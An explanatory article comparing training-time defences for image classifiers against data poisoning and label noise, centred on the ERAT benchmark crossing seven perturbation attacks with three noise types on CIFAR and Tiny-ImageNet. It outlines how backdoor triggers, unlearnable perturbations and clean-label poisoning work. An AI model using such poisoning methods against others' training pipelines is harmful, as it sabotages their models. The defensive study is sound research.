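# Benchmarking training-time defences against data poisoning and label noise

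## How training data get corrupted, and what a training-time defence does

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training examples. Label noise means that some of those examples are wrongly labelled for any reason, such as a careless annotator, an ambiguous picture or an image search that returned the wrong thing. Large datasets are vulnerable to both because nobody checks every item. A training-time defence changes the training procedure to try to produce a good model even when some of the data are corrupted.

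To compare such defences, researchers corrupt a clean image dataset, train a separate model on it with each defence, and count how many new images each model classifies correctly. They choose the type and amount of corruption, and the ranking of the defences can depend on that choice.

### One image and its label

Each training pair in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, consists of an image x and a label y, such as a photograph of a dog and the label "dog". The image is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. A neural network turns this list into a probability for every class. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the recorded label. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the loss on the dog photograph is about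 0.1. If the label is instead recorded as "truck" and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

Label noise changes the label y but not the input x. Symmetric noise draws the wrong label at random from the other classes, so a dog is as likely to be mislabelled as a truck as it is to be mislabelled as a cat. Asymmetric noise replaces a given class only with one similar class. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) fixed these substitutions for CIFAR-10 in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*: truck to automobile, bird to airplane, deer to horse, and cat and dog into each other. A dog can then only be mislabelled as a cat, and a frog always keeps its label. The related dataset CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in twenty groups of five (beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale form one), and asymmetric noise changes a label to the next class in its group. *Stop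 Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) still uses the CIFAR-10 pairs, and explains that they are harder than random flips because the wrong labels are visually plausible.

Instance-dependent noise is label error that depends on the particular image. For example, a photograph of a dog can lose so much contrast that the fur and snout disappear and the silhouette could pass for a black cat (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*). A common method for producing such errors comes from *Part-dependent Label Noise* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2020). For each image, it draws a flip rate from a normal distribution around the desired average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and cut off at 0 and 1. It then multiplies the pixel values by random weights to get a score for every wrong class, scales the scores into probabilities that add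 up to the flip rate, and draws a label. The pixels therefore affect which wrong label an image is likely to get, but not how likely it is to be mislabelled. A faded photograph of a dog is at no higher risk than a sharp one, which differs from the human errors that motivated the idea.

Other recipes are also called instance-dependent noise. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) divides the training set into 50 groups and gives each group its own random table of flip probabilities. Instance-dependent noise can also spread labels unevenly across classes. *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to CIFAR-10 at a rate of 60%, and one class ended up with 27,634 of the 50,000 labels.

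Unlike label noise, availability poisoning alters the image and keeps the label. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds to each training image x a perturbation δ too faint to see. To bring the loss on x + δ close to zero, the method alternates between briefly training a stand-in network and adjusting δ to lower that network's loss further. The paper tests a separate perturbation for every image (sample-wise) and one shared perturbation for each class (class-wise). On ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, the sample-wise version cut accuracy on ordinary test images from 94.77% to 19.93%, and the class-wise version cut it from 94.95% to 16.42%.

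The reason this works is easier to see with class-wise perturbations. Every dog image carries the same faint pattern, which predicts the label perfectly, so the network learns the pattern instead of the dog. Test images don't carry the pattern, so the learned rule is useless on them. Huang and colleagues explain sample-wise perturbations differently, arguing that an example whose loss is already near zero gives the network almost nothing to correct. Later work, which *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) summarises, treats both kinds of perturbation as shortcuts hidden in the image.

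In the literature on these attacks, "unlearnable examples", "availability attacks" and "delusive attacks" all refer to much the same thing. Huang and colleagues call the person who adds the perturbation the defender, because they are thinking of people who protect their own photographs against unauthorised training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, distinguish unlearnable data from availability poisoning by its purpose, which is protection rather than sabotage. The mathematics is the same for both purposes, and from the perspective of whoever trains the model, the person who adds the perturbation is the attacker.

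Targeted poisoning has the much narrower aim of making a network misclassify one chosen test image. For example, an attacker who wants a particular photograph of a bird to be classified as "dog" can slightly alter a few dog images in the training set so that the network represents them internally much as it represents the bird. The attacker leaves their "dog" labels in place. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of manipulation feature collision. A network that learns to classify the altered images as dogs will tend to classify the bird as a dog too, even though the bird photograph is unaltered. This is a clean-label attack, meaning that the altered images still look correctly labelled to a person inspecting the training data.

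A backdoor attack requires the attacker to act twice, first on the training data and then when the model is in use. In the classic version, BadNets, the attacker stamps a small patch, called the trigger, on some training images and changes their labels to a target class. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) whiten 3% of the pixels, in the bottom right corner, and for CIFAR-10 change the label to "airplane", so a dog with a white corner is labelled an airplane. The trained model still recognises ordinary dogs as well as ever, but it classifies anything with a white corner as an airplane. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, usually distorting them further so that the network comes to rely on the trigger.

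### A common notation

All of these corruptions fit one description. Let q(x', y' | x, y) be the probability that the clean pair (x, y) enters the training set as (x', y'). Write K for the number of classes, and 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Symmetric noise that flips a label with probability κ is then

q(x', y' | x, y) = 1[x' = x] · (1 − κ) if y' = y, and 1[x' = x] · κ/(K − 1) if y' ≠ y.

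The factor 1[x' = x] says only that the image stays as it was. For asymmetric noise, let g(y) be the class that replaces y, for instance g(dog) = cat. For every class that has a replacement,

q(x', y' | x, y) = 1[x' = x] · ( (1 − κ) · 1[y' = y] + κ · 1[y' = g(y)] ),

and the remaining classes pass through unchanged. For a backdoor, let s(x) be the image with the trigger stamped on it, t the target class, and ρ the share of the training set that the attacker alters. Then

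q(x', y' | x, y) = (1 − ρ) · 1[x' = x] · 1[y' = y] + ρ · 1[x' = s(x)] · 1[y' = t].

Mozafari and colleagues describe the same three cases in two steps, using one formula for the effect of corruption and a separate rate for how often it occurs; here, q includes the rate. Instance-dependent noise replaces the constant κ with a probability that varies with x. Availability poisoning of a whole dataset puts all the probability on the single pair (x + δ, y).

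The notation does not show that random noise corrupts each pair independently, whereas an attacker computes δ using a network trained on the whole dataset. For a poisoning attack, q is therefore defined only after the attacker has computed δ.

The notation can also describe both kinds of damage at once. *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour, 2026), a paper on generative models, treats corruption of the data and corruption of the label as two channels, q_x and q_y. If the two channels act separately on the clean pair, a combined corruption is their product. For example, an image of a dog is perturbed and also labelled "cat". Zhang and colleagues built their 2024 test from such combinations.

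### How much corruption

The noise rate κ is the probability that a training label flips. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.6 for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, which leaves the dog its label with probability 0.4 and gives each of the nine wrong labels a probability of about 0.07. (Some papers, among them *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), let the random draw land on the true label as well, so that fewer labels are wrong than the stated rate suggests.)

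The same value of κ can be harder to handle under asymmetric noise than under symmetric noise. Under symmetric noise with ten classes, "dog" remains the most frequent label among images of dogs until κ reaches 0.9. Under asymmetric noise, "cat" becomes more frequent once κ passes 0.5, so the most frequent label in the data is wrong. Patrini and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10 with a rate of 0.6. A 14-layer network reached 57.6% accuracy with ordinary training and 84.5% when they corrected the loss using the true table of flip probabilities. The table supplied information missing from the data, which a defence without the table cannot reasonably be expected to recover. This may be why experimenters usually stop at 0.4 for asymmetric noise, the value that Zhang and colleagues use.

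The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the change δ that the attacker may make to an image, measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest absolute entry. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget allows a small change to every pixel, while an ℓ2 budget allows larger changes to a few pixels if the rest change very little, so budgets in the two norms are hard to compare without a conversion. The defence budget is the perturbation size that the defender prepares for, which may differ from the attacker's budget.

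The poisoning rate ρ is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 2% means 1,000 altered images. In the experiments of Mozafari and colleagues, a backdoor attack worked practically every time with a trigger in 2% of the images. Availability poisoning, by contrast, requires altering nearly all the training examples. When Huang and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean, accuracy was still 86.85%, against 84.30% for a network trained only on the clean 20%. The perturbed images added almost nothing, but they didn't prevent the network from learning from the clean ones.

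### Before, during and after training

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoor defences, sorts them by the stage at which they act, and the same division works equally well for the other corruptions. Before training, a defender can clean the data by looking for suspicious examples and removing or relabelling them. After training, a defender can try to repair the model. A training-time defence acts during training. It requires the training data and full control of the training run, but not knowledge of which examples are bad. About a third of the defences in the survey are of this kind.

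The method of Mozafari and colleagues is an example of repair. They train the damaged model a little further on only corrupted examples, note the direction its weights move, and shift the weights the opposite way. For a large pre-trained image model with 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 51.9% to 91.8%. Such a method is for someone who no longer has the training data, so a comparison with training-time defences would have to allow for this difference.

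Training-time defences are less sharply separated from defences applied before training. Image Shortcut Squeezing compresses the training images to remove perturbations. This step could happen before training starts, but Zhang and colleagues compare it with methods that change the training itself.

### Three recurring ideas

Adversarial training is the main answer to perturbed images. At each step the defender searches, within the defence budget, for the perturbation that raises the network's loss the most, and then trains the network on the image with that perturbation added. In symbols, the defender chooses the weights θ to minimise the average over the training set of

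max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( f_θ(x' + δ), y' ).

The search usually takes several small steps along the sign of the gradient, clipping the result back into the budget after each. If the attacker moved the image by at most ε, the clean image x lies within ε of the poisoned image x'. The worst loss in that neighbourhood is therefore at least as large as the loss on x, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the clean loss. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for attacks that slightly perturb correctly labelled examples. The argument requires that the label is right, that the defence budget covers the attacker's perturbation in the relevant norm, and that training actually reduces the worst-case loss. Against the perturbations of Huang and colleagues, adversarial training gave an accuracy of about 79%, compared with 19.93% for ordinary training.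 It can also reduce accuracy when the data are clean; on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 89.05% with adversarial training and 95.20% without. If the label is wrong, the method makes matters worse in one respect, because it teaches the network to give the wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood.

The main defence against wrong labels is to discard examples with high loss. Networks tend to learn simple and frequent patterns first and memorise the exceptions later. Early in training, a dog labelled "truck" therefore still has a high loss, and a defender can set such examples aside and train on the rest. In the well-known Co-teaching method, two networks train side by side and each picks low-loss examples for the other. The cut-off is difficult to set, and Xia and colleagues object that these methods rely on an accurate noise rate, which nobody supplies in practice. A rare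 but correctly labelled example, such as a dog in an odd pose, also has a high loss and is discarded too. Against availability poisoning the rule does more harm than good, because the attacker has chosen the perturbations to make the loss small. Backdoors are also hard to filter out this way, because, as Mozafari and colleagues point out, a trigger is a consistent pattern that a network learns easily, whereas it has to memorise random label errors one by one.

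Semi-supervised learning lets a defence discard a suspect label but still train on the image. With 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, removing whole examples would lose 30,000 of the 50,000 images even if the selection were perfect, and most of those images are good photographs with the wrong label. The network instead makes a prediction on a lightly altered copy of the image, such as a mirrored one, and this prediction serves as the target for a heavily altered copy. The total loss is the ordinary loss on the examples that kept their labels plus λ times the mismatch between prediction and target on the others. The weight λ typically starts at zero and grows as the predictions improve. DivideMix, a frequent baseline, works this way and separates the two groups by fitting two bell curves to the distribution of losses. Because the network trains on its own predictions, it can reinforce its mistakes,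 such as confusing dogs with cats. The procedure also doesn't clean the images, so any perturbation that came with a wrong label remains after the label is removed.

### The datasets and the two measures

Three image datasets recur throughout this work. The figures below follow the description in Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Training images per class | Test images per class | Accuracy of pure guessing |
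|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 500 | 50 | 0.5% |

A model with 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has learned nothing, because guessing would do as well, but the same accuracy on CIFAR-100 is ten times better than chance. The number of images per class also matters. With 60% symmetric noise, a CIFAR-10 class still has about 2,000 correctly labelled images, and a CIFAR-100 class has about 200.

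Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. It is the only measure needed for label noise and availability poisoning, because the only harm they do is to lower it, and they involve no trigger or chosen wrong answer to test for. Because it is an average, though, it can hide harm concentrated in one class. Huang and colleagues perturbed only the bird class of CIFAR-10. With class-wise perturbations, the resulting model misclassified nearly all test birds, while accuracy on the other classes hardly fell. Overall accuracy can drop by at most about ten points in such a case.

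Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong answer. For targeted poisoning, an attempt is a whole training run with its own chosen test image. For a backdoor, it is a single test image with the trigger added, and the rate is the probability that f(s(x)) = t. (If the count includes images that belong to the target class anyway, a flawless model on CIFAR-10 scores 10%, so it is better to leave them out.)

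Evaluating a defence against backdoors requires measuring both clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy alone doesn't reveal a backdoor, because the attack is designed to leave the classification of ordinary images unchanged. A low attack success rate is not enough either, since a network that can no longer recognise anything also fails to recognise the trigger. Mozafari and colleagues report such a case on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%, where a repair method called Potion reduced the attack success rate to 0.5% but also reduced clean accuracy to 10.5%.

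## The combined test: seven image perturbations crossed with three kinds of label noise

Researchers have built and tested most training-time defences for either perturbed images or wrong labels, but web data can easily contain both. For instance, a photographer may perturb her pictures to prevent unauthorised training, and an annotator may later mislabel some of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that existing defences overlook this case. Their 2024 paper presents a test for it and a defence called ERAT (Effective and Robust Adversarial Training).

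Combining the two corruptions is likely to weaken the defences, because each kind of defence relies on a condition that the other corruption can break. The guarantee that Tao and colleagues proved for adversarial training requires correct labels, and discarding high-loss examples works only if wrong labels are hard to fit.

Peng-Fei Zhang and Zi Huang had already presented one method for both corruptions, MSPL, in December 2023, in *Multi-head Siamese Prototype Learning against both Data and Label Corruption* (2024). MSPL trains a Siamese network, which processes several versions of the same image with shared weights, to treat those versions alike. Some of the versions are adversarial examples generated during training. The method also learns prototypes, which are representative points for the classes in the network's internal space. To find wrong labels, it uses the distribution of errors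 over the whole dataset and within each class, and it then treats the images with suspect labels as unlabelled data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the weakness of MSPL is that it requires prior knowledge of the type of corruption. They designed ERAT to work without it.

### The seven perturbations

The test uses seven attacks, each of which perturbs the whole training set. They differ in what the attacker optimises, which norm limits the perturbation, and whether each image or each class gets its own perturbation.

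L2C ("learning to confuse") expresses the aim of availability poisoning most directly. The attacker trains a generator q, a network with weights ξ that takes an image and returns a perturbation for it. The attacker chooses ξ to

maximise the average of loss( f_θ*(x), y ), where θ* minimises the average of loss( f_θ(x + q_ξ(x)), y ).

The second half describes a victim who trains normally on the perturbed images. The first half is the goal of making the resulting network do as badly as possible on clean images. This is hard to solve because any change to the generator changes the outcome of an entire training run.

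UP ("unlearnable perturbations") is the method of Huang and colleagues, which lowers the training loss instead. Zhang and colleagues use the class-wise version. (Their text has L2C generating these perturbations, which is probably a slip, because the instructions for their code refer users to the original Unlearnable Examples program.)

AA stands for AutoAttack, which researchers normally use to fool a trained model at test time. Here, the images it generates are used as training data. Zhang and colleagues describe AutoAttack as a parameter-free version of the stepwise gradient search in adversarial training.

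The other four come from Tao and colleagues. For three of them, the attacker uses a trained network with fixed weights θ'. AP ("adversarial perturbations") minimises loss( f_θ'(x + δ), t ), where t is a chosen wrong class. A dog photograph might acquire faint features that the fixed network associates with cats, but keep the label "dog". A new network trained on such images learns to associate those features with dogs, and then misclassifies real cats. UAP ("universal adversarial perturbations") has the same aim but uses one shared perturbation per class. UHP ("universal hypocritical perturbations") also uses one perturbation per class, but minimises loss( f_θ'(x + δ), y ) for the true class y, which makes dogs look even more like dogs to the fixed network. In URP ("universal random perturbations"), the attacker adds the same random noise to every image of a class, without optimising it.

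Pushing images towards the right class can do damage, and Tao and colleagues use a small model to explain why. Let the label y be +1 or −1. Each example has one strong feature with mean y and d weak features with mean ηy, where η is small. All the features carry independent random noise of equal size. The best classifier weights each feature by its mean for the class y = +1, adds them up, and takes the sign of the total. The attacker can move every feature by up to 2η.

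If the attacker pushes the weak features towards the wrong label, their average becomes −ηy, and the best classifier for the altered data gives each of them the weight −η. On a clean example, the total then points in the right direction by

1 · 1 + d · (−η) · η = 1 − dη²

on average. For η = 0.01, this becomes negative once there are more than 10,000 weak features, and the classifier is then wrong more often than right. If the attacker instead pushes the weak features towards the correct label, their average becomes 3ηy. The classifier trusts them three times as much as it should, and their random noise causes extra mistakes. Tao and colleagues prove that both attacks raise the error on clean data and that the push towards the wrong label raises it more. AP and UAP correspond to that push, and UHP to the push towards the correct label.

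| Attack | What the attacker seeks | Norm and budget on CIFAR | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2C | High loss on clean images after training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Per image |
| UP | Low loss on a network trained alongside | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Per class |
| AA | Misclassification by a finished network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Per image |
| AP | Low loss for a chosen wrong class | ℓ2, 0.5 | Per image |
| UAP | Low loss for a chosen wrong class | ℓ2, 0.5 | Per class |
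| UHP | Low loss for the true class | ℓ2, 0.5 | Per class |
| URP | Nothing; the noise is random | ℓ2, 0.5 | Per class |

For Tiny-ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues list a single budget for all seven attacks, 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Three kinds of label noise and 63 cells

Zhang and colleagues combine each of seven attacks with three kinds of label noise in turn: instance-dependent noise at a rate of 0.6, symmetric noise at 0.6 and asymmetric noise at 0.4. This gives 21 combinations, or cells, for each dataset, and 63 across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They measure clean accuracy in each cell.

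On CIFAR-10, the share of wrong labels differs more between asymmetric and symmetric noise than the noise rates do. If the asymmetric flips follow the usual pairs, they affect only five of the ten classes, so a rate of 0.4 makes about 20% of all labels wrong. Symmetric noise at 0.6 makes about 60% wrong. On CIFAR-100, every class has a neighbour to flip to, so asymmetric noise at 0.4 makes about 40% of the labels wrong.

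### How ERAT trains a network

ERAT combines a filter for wrong labels with adversarial training. During a warm-up, the network trains on all the given labels, using both the supplied images and adversarially perturbed copies. The warm-up lasts for 10 of the 100 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 30 of 100 on CIFAR-100. ERAT then sorts the labels afresh at the start of every later pass.

To sort them, ERAT gives each example the score

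S(x, y) = ‖P(x) − y‖²,

where P(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and y is a list with 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere. A low score means that the network agrees with the label. Unlike the cross-entropy, the score also depends on how the network distributes the remaining probability. Suppose the recorded label is "dog" and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.4. If it gives the other 0.6 to "cat", the score is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. If it spreads the 0.6 evenly over the nine other classes, the score is only 0.40. The cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases. ERAT therefore treats a label as more suspect if the network strongly favours one particular alternative.

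The cut-off is the average score over the dataset, so nobody has to supply the noise rate. Labels that score at or below the cut-off count as provisionally clean.

A selection by score alone can be badly lopsided. In the CIFAR-10 example in which instance-dependent noise gave one class more than half the labels, most of the lowest scores after the warm-up belonged to that class. ERAT therefore keeps the total number of selected labels but redistributes it. It computes S_k, the average score of class k among the labels selected in the previous pass, and gives the class the share

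R_k = (1 − S_k)^η / Σ_j (1 − S_j)^η.

Within each class, it then keeps the examples with the lowest scores until the quota is full. The η in this formula is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the feature strength η in Tao and colleagues' model. At η = 0, every class gets an equal share. Zhang and colleagues use 0.1, which keeps the shares nearly equal. For two classes with average scores of 0.1 and 0.5, the quotas then differ by only about 6%. At η = 1, the first class's quota would be 1.8 times the second's.

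The adversarial half of the method searches for a perturbation δ that maximises

‖P(x + δ) − P(x)‖² + loss( P(x + δ), y ).

The search takes seven gradient steps towards a perturbation that both changes the network's prediction and makes it disagree with the label. ERAT runs this search over two families of perturbations, one limited in the ℓ∞ norm and the other in the ℓ2 norm. Zhang and colleagues motivate this choice with an experiment on CIFAR-10 without label noise. Adversarial training in the ℓ∞ norm reached 78.63% accuracy against L2C but only 10.01% against AP, whose budget is in the ℓ2 norm. Training in the ℓ2 norm reached 77.2% against AP but only 13.27% against UP, about the level of guessing. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's norm therefore needs to prepare for both.

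Running both searches on every image is slow, so ERAT picks one of the two families at random during training. This reduced training time on CIFAR-10 from about 28.1 hours to 17.8. ERAT needs a defence budget, which Zhang and colleagues set to 8/255 and 0.5, the same sizes the attackers use.

The last part of ERAT is its training loss, L_l + λL_u. For images whose labels passed the selection, L_l sums the cross-entropy on three versions: a strongly altered copy of the image, the adversarially perturbed image, and a strongly altered copy of the perturbed image. For the remaining images, ERAT replaces the label with the network's prediction on a lightly altered copy, as is usual in semi-supervised learning. L_u measures the squared distance between this target and the predictions on the same three versions. Images with wrong labels therefore still help the network to resist perturbations. The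 weight λ rises from 0 to 25 early in training.

### The rivals

Zhang and colleagues compare ERAT with seven other ways of training the same network, a 34-layer ResNet:

- CE is ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss and no defence.
- AT is adversarial training after Tao and colleagues, in one norm, which matches the attacker's.
- ISS, or Image Shortcut Squeezing, compresses the images to destroy the perturbations.
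- DAT is a label-noise method that makes the network's internal features similar for examples with clean and noisy labels.
- DivideMix separates clean from noisy labels by their losses and treats the noisy ones as unlabelled.
- UNICON does much the same but selects equally from every class, and adds contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent different versions of an image alike.
- MSPL is the 2023 method for both corruptions, and it receives the type of corruption as an input.

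On clean data, all of them work reasonably well. UNICON has the highest accuracy on all three datasets, with 95.6% on CIFAR-10, 72.5% on CIFAR-100 and 63.1% on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Results

ERAT has the highest accuracy in 48 of the 63 cells, with 18 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on each of the other two datasets. MSPL is highest in 13 cells and UNICON in two. The table gives each method's accuracy on clean data and its average over the 21 corrupted cells, calculated from the paper's individual results.

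| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 95.2% | 19.2% | 66.5% | 13.7% | 57.4% | 4.6% |
| AT | 89.1% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 11.5% | 51.6% | 10.9% |
| ISS | 86.4% | 16.9% | 59.8% | 8.4% | 49.7% | 4.1% |
| DAT | 84.2% | 23.5% | 60.1% | 13.5% | 52.9% | 8.7% |
| DivideMix | 93.5% | 27.1% | 63.2% | 14.8% | 62.9% | 11.2% |
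| UNICON | 95.6% | 42.6% | 72.5% | 30.6% | 63.1% | 16.4% |
| MSPL | 92.7% | 78.9% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 61.6% | 33.2% |
| ERAT | 93.8% | 85.0% | 69.9% | 54.9% | 62.9% | 36.4% |

The two methods designed for both corruptions are far ahead of the rest. The gap between these two is smaller, at 6.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 6.5 on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues report improvements of 8.3%, 13.5% and 10.7%, but these appear to be relative gains. On CIFAR-100, for example, 54.9 is about 13.5% more than 48.3.

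The single-purpose defences often do little better than guessing. With asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, image compression reaches only 10.08% to 10.34% accuracy in five of the seven cells. Over all the corrupted CIFAR-10 cells, image compression does slightly worse than no defence. DivideMix, which reaches 93.5% on clean CIFAR-10, falls to 11.13% when UAP is combined with instance-dependent noise and to 11.78% when UP is combined with asymmetric noise. On Tiny-ImageNet, DivideMix stays below 1% in 11 of the 12 cells with class-wise perturbations. Failures this severe may partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues configured the competing defences.

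AP and UAP have the same objective, norm and budget on CIFAR-10, and differ only in that AP gives each image its own perturbation while UAP gives each class one. With symmetric label noise, DivideMix reaches 71.02% against AP but only 16.54% against UAP, and UNICON reaches 82.11% against AP but only 14.68% against UAP. Label-noise methods can evidently tolerate some perturbed images, but not a pattern shared by a whole class. Even URP, which is unoptimised random noise, reduces DivideMix to 13.17% with symmetric label noise.

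Adversarial training has a different weakness, instance-dependent noise. On CIFAR-10, it averages 76.4% with asymmetric noise and 58.3% with symmetric noise, so it copes fairly well with perturbed images even when many labels are wrong. With instance-dependent noise, it averages 14.8%, slightly less than ordinary training. One reason may be that one class then holds more than half the labels, and adversarial training has no means of correcting this imbalance.

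Adversarial training scores higher against AP with asymmetric label noise (80.9%) than in the experiment without label noise (77.2%), and the same happens with UAP, UHP and URP. Wrong labels should not help, so the gaps probably come from different experimental settings or chance variation between training runs. The paper gives one number per cell and no measure of spread, so small differences are hard to interpret. ERAT and its best rival are less than one point apart in nine of the 63 cells, and ERAT wins three of these. It wins 45 of the other 54.

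ERAT's clearest defeats are on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, where MSPL wins four of the seven cells and has the higher average (54.2% to 53.0%). With UP, MSPL reaches 44.58% and ERAT only 36.82%. MSPL also wins on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise against UAP (90.73% to 88.94%) and UHP (89.33% to 86.16%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MSPL knows the type of corruption. UNICON's two wins are both against L2C on Tiny-ImageNet, where it reaches 43.27% with instance-dependent noise and ERAT reaches 39.37%. This is surprising because UNICON has no defence against perturbations, but L2C may be a weak attack on that dataset. DivideMix reaches only 22.58% against L2C with symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 but 31.89% on Tiny-ImageNet, even though Tiny-ImageNet is a much harder dataset.

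Zhang and colleagues also conclude that instance-dependent noise is the most harmful kind. For the best rival in each cell, this holds on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 the best rivals average 47.0% with instance-dependent noise and only 44.4% with asymmetric noise. ERAT does about equally well on CIFAR-100 with instance-dependent and symmetric noise. On Tiny-ImageNet, they report in the text that ERAT averages 49.41% with symmetric noise, but the seven cells average 38.2%, which is about five points above the average with instance-dependent noise (33.0%), not sixteen. The results for DAT probably contain a copying error as well, because its accuracies against L2C and AA on Tiny-ImageNet are identical to two decimals for all three kinds of noise. Neither error affects the count of wins.

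### Which corruption comes first

A full specification of a combined corruption includes which label the attacker used to make the perturbation. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) defines such an attack as a function δ(x, y) of an image and its label. If the labels have already changed, the attacker may use the wrong ones to make the perturbations.

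If a class-wise perturbation is applied to CIFAR-10 before 60% symmetric noise, all 5,000 dog images carry the dog pattern. The noise then leaves about 2,000 of them labelled "dog" and gives about 333 to each of the nine other labels. The pattern matches the recorded label 40% of the time.

Now suppose the labels flip first and the attacker then perturbs each image according to its recorded label. Of the roughly 5,000 images labelled "dog", 2,000 show dogs and 3,000 show something else. All of them carry the dog pattern, and the pattern always matches the recorded label.

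A label filter's task is very different in the two cases. Consider a network that relies entirely on the pattern. If the perturbation came first, the network's best prediction for an image with the dog pattern is a probability of 0.4 for "dog" and about 0.07 for each other class. ERAT's score is then 0.40 if the image is labelled "dog" and 1.07 if it has any other label. The average is 0.80, so the cut-off separates right from wrong labels perfectly. The pattern has helped to clean the labels, but the network has not learned to recognise dogs and will fail on test images, which carry no pattern.

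If the labels were flipped first, the same network can fit every recorded label, right or wrong. All the scores are then zero, so the filter cannot tell wrong labels from right ones. Only adversarial training, or some other way of suppressing the pattern, can make the wrong labels detectable again. This order should be harder for DivideMix and similar methods, and probably for ERAT too.

Experiments support the assumption that a network will follow the added pattern rather than the picture. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that when a perturbation made for an image of one class was added to an image of another, networks trained on perturbed data predicted the class of the perturbation. There is also evidence that changing the labels after the perturbations are made can weaken an attack. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) reports that perturbations overfit to the labels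 they were made for. In one experiment, perturbations made for an ImageNet model's predicted labels did not prevent training with the original CIFAR-10 labels.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the image perturbation and the label noise are independent. This corresponds to the case in which the perturbation follows the true class, since a perturbation that follows the recorded label depends on the noise. Their published code is consistent with this, because users generate the perturbed images with the original attack programs before training begins, but neither the paper nor the instructions state the order in which the two corruptions are applied. The order also matters for instance-dependent noise, because the recipe computes wrong labels from the pixels, and it is unclear whether those pixels already contain the perturbation.

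In practice, images can be perturbed before or after they are labelled. A photographer who perturbs her pictures before posting them acts before any annotator sees them. An attacker who tampers with a finished dataset can read the recorded labels, including any mistakes. Zhang and colleagues list a joint attack on images and labels as future work, and their 63 cells don't show how ERAT would perform against one.

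### Later work on both corruptions

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full crossing of several optimised perturbations with several kinds of label noise, but a few come close. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025) proposes a defence for noisy inputs and corrupted labels. The defence estimates the quality of each training example, prunes neurons that respond to the bad ones, and then trains the network further. The paper defines input noise more broadly than Zhang and colleagues do, including faulty sensors and missing values as well as deliberate perturbations.

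Kurucu and colleagues, whose 2026 framework describes image and label corruption as two channels, test the channels separately, keeping the images clean in their label-noise experiments. Their image corruptions include setting 15% of an image's pixels at random to black or white, which is visible damage rather than an optimised attack.

Islam and colleagues link the two corruptions directly. They degrade an image and derive a wrong label from the degraded version. A network can then train on that label with either the clean or the degraded image. If it trains on the degraded image, the label error depends on the image corruption, which the independence assumption excludes. They find that a wrong label can then be as easy to fit as a right one, because it is plausible for the degraded image. Co-teaching and DivideMix rely on a difference in loss between wrong and right labels, and this difference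 disappears, much as it does when an attacker perturbs images according to their recorded labels.

Another related test replaces the attacker's pattern with a misleading regularity already in the data, such as a background that usually accompanies one class. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) adds label noise to such benchmarks. In one setting, the noise affects only minority groups, the examples that break the regularity, at rates of up to 60%. This is a severe test because those are the examples from which a network could learn not to rely on the regularity.

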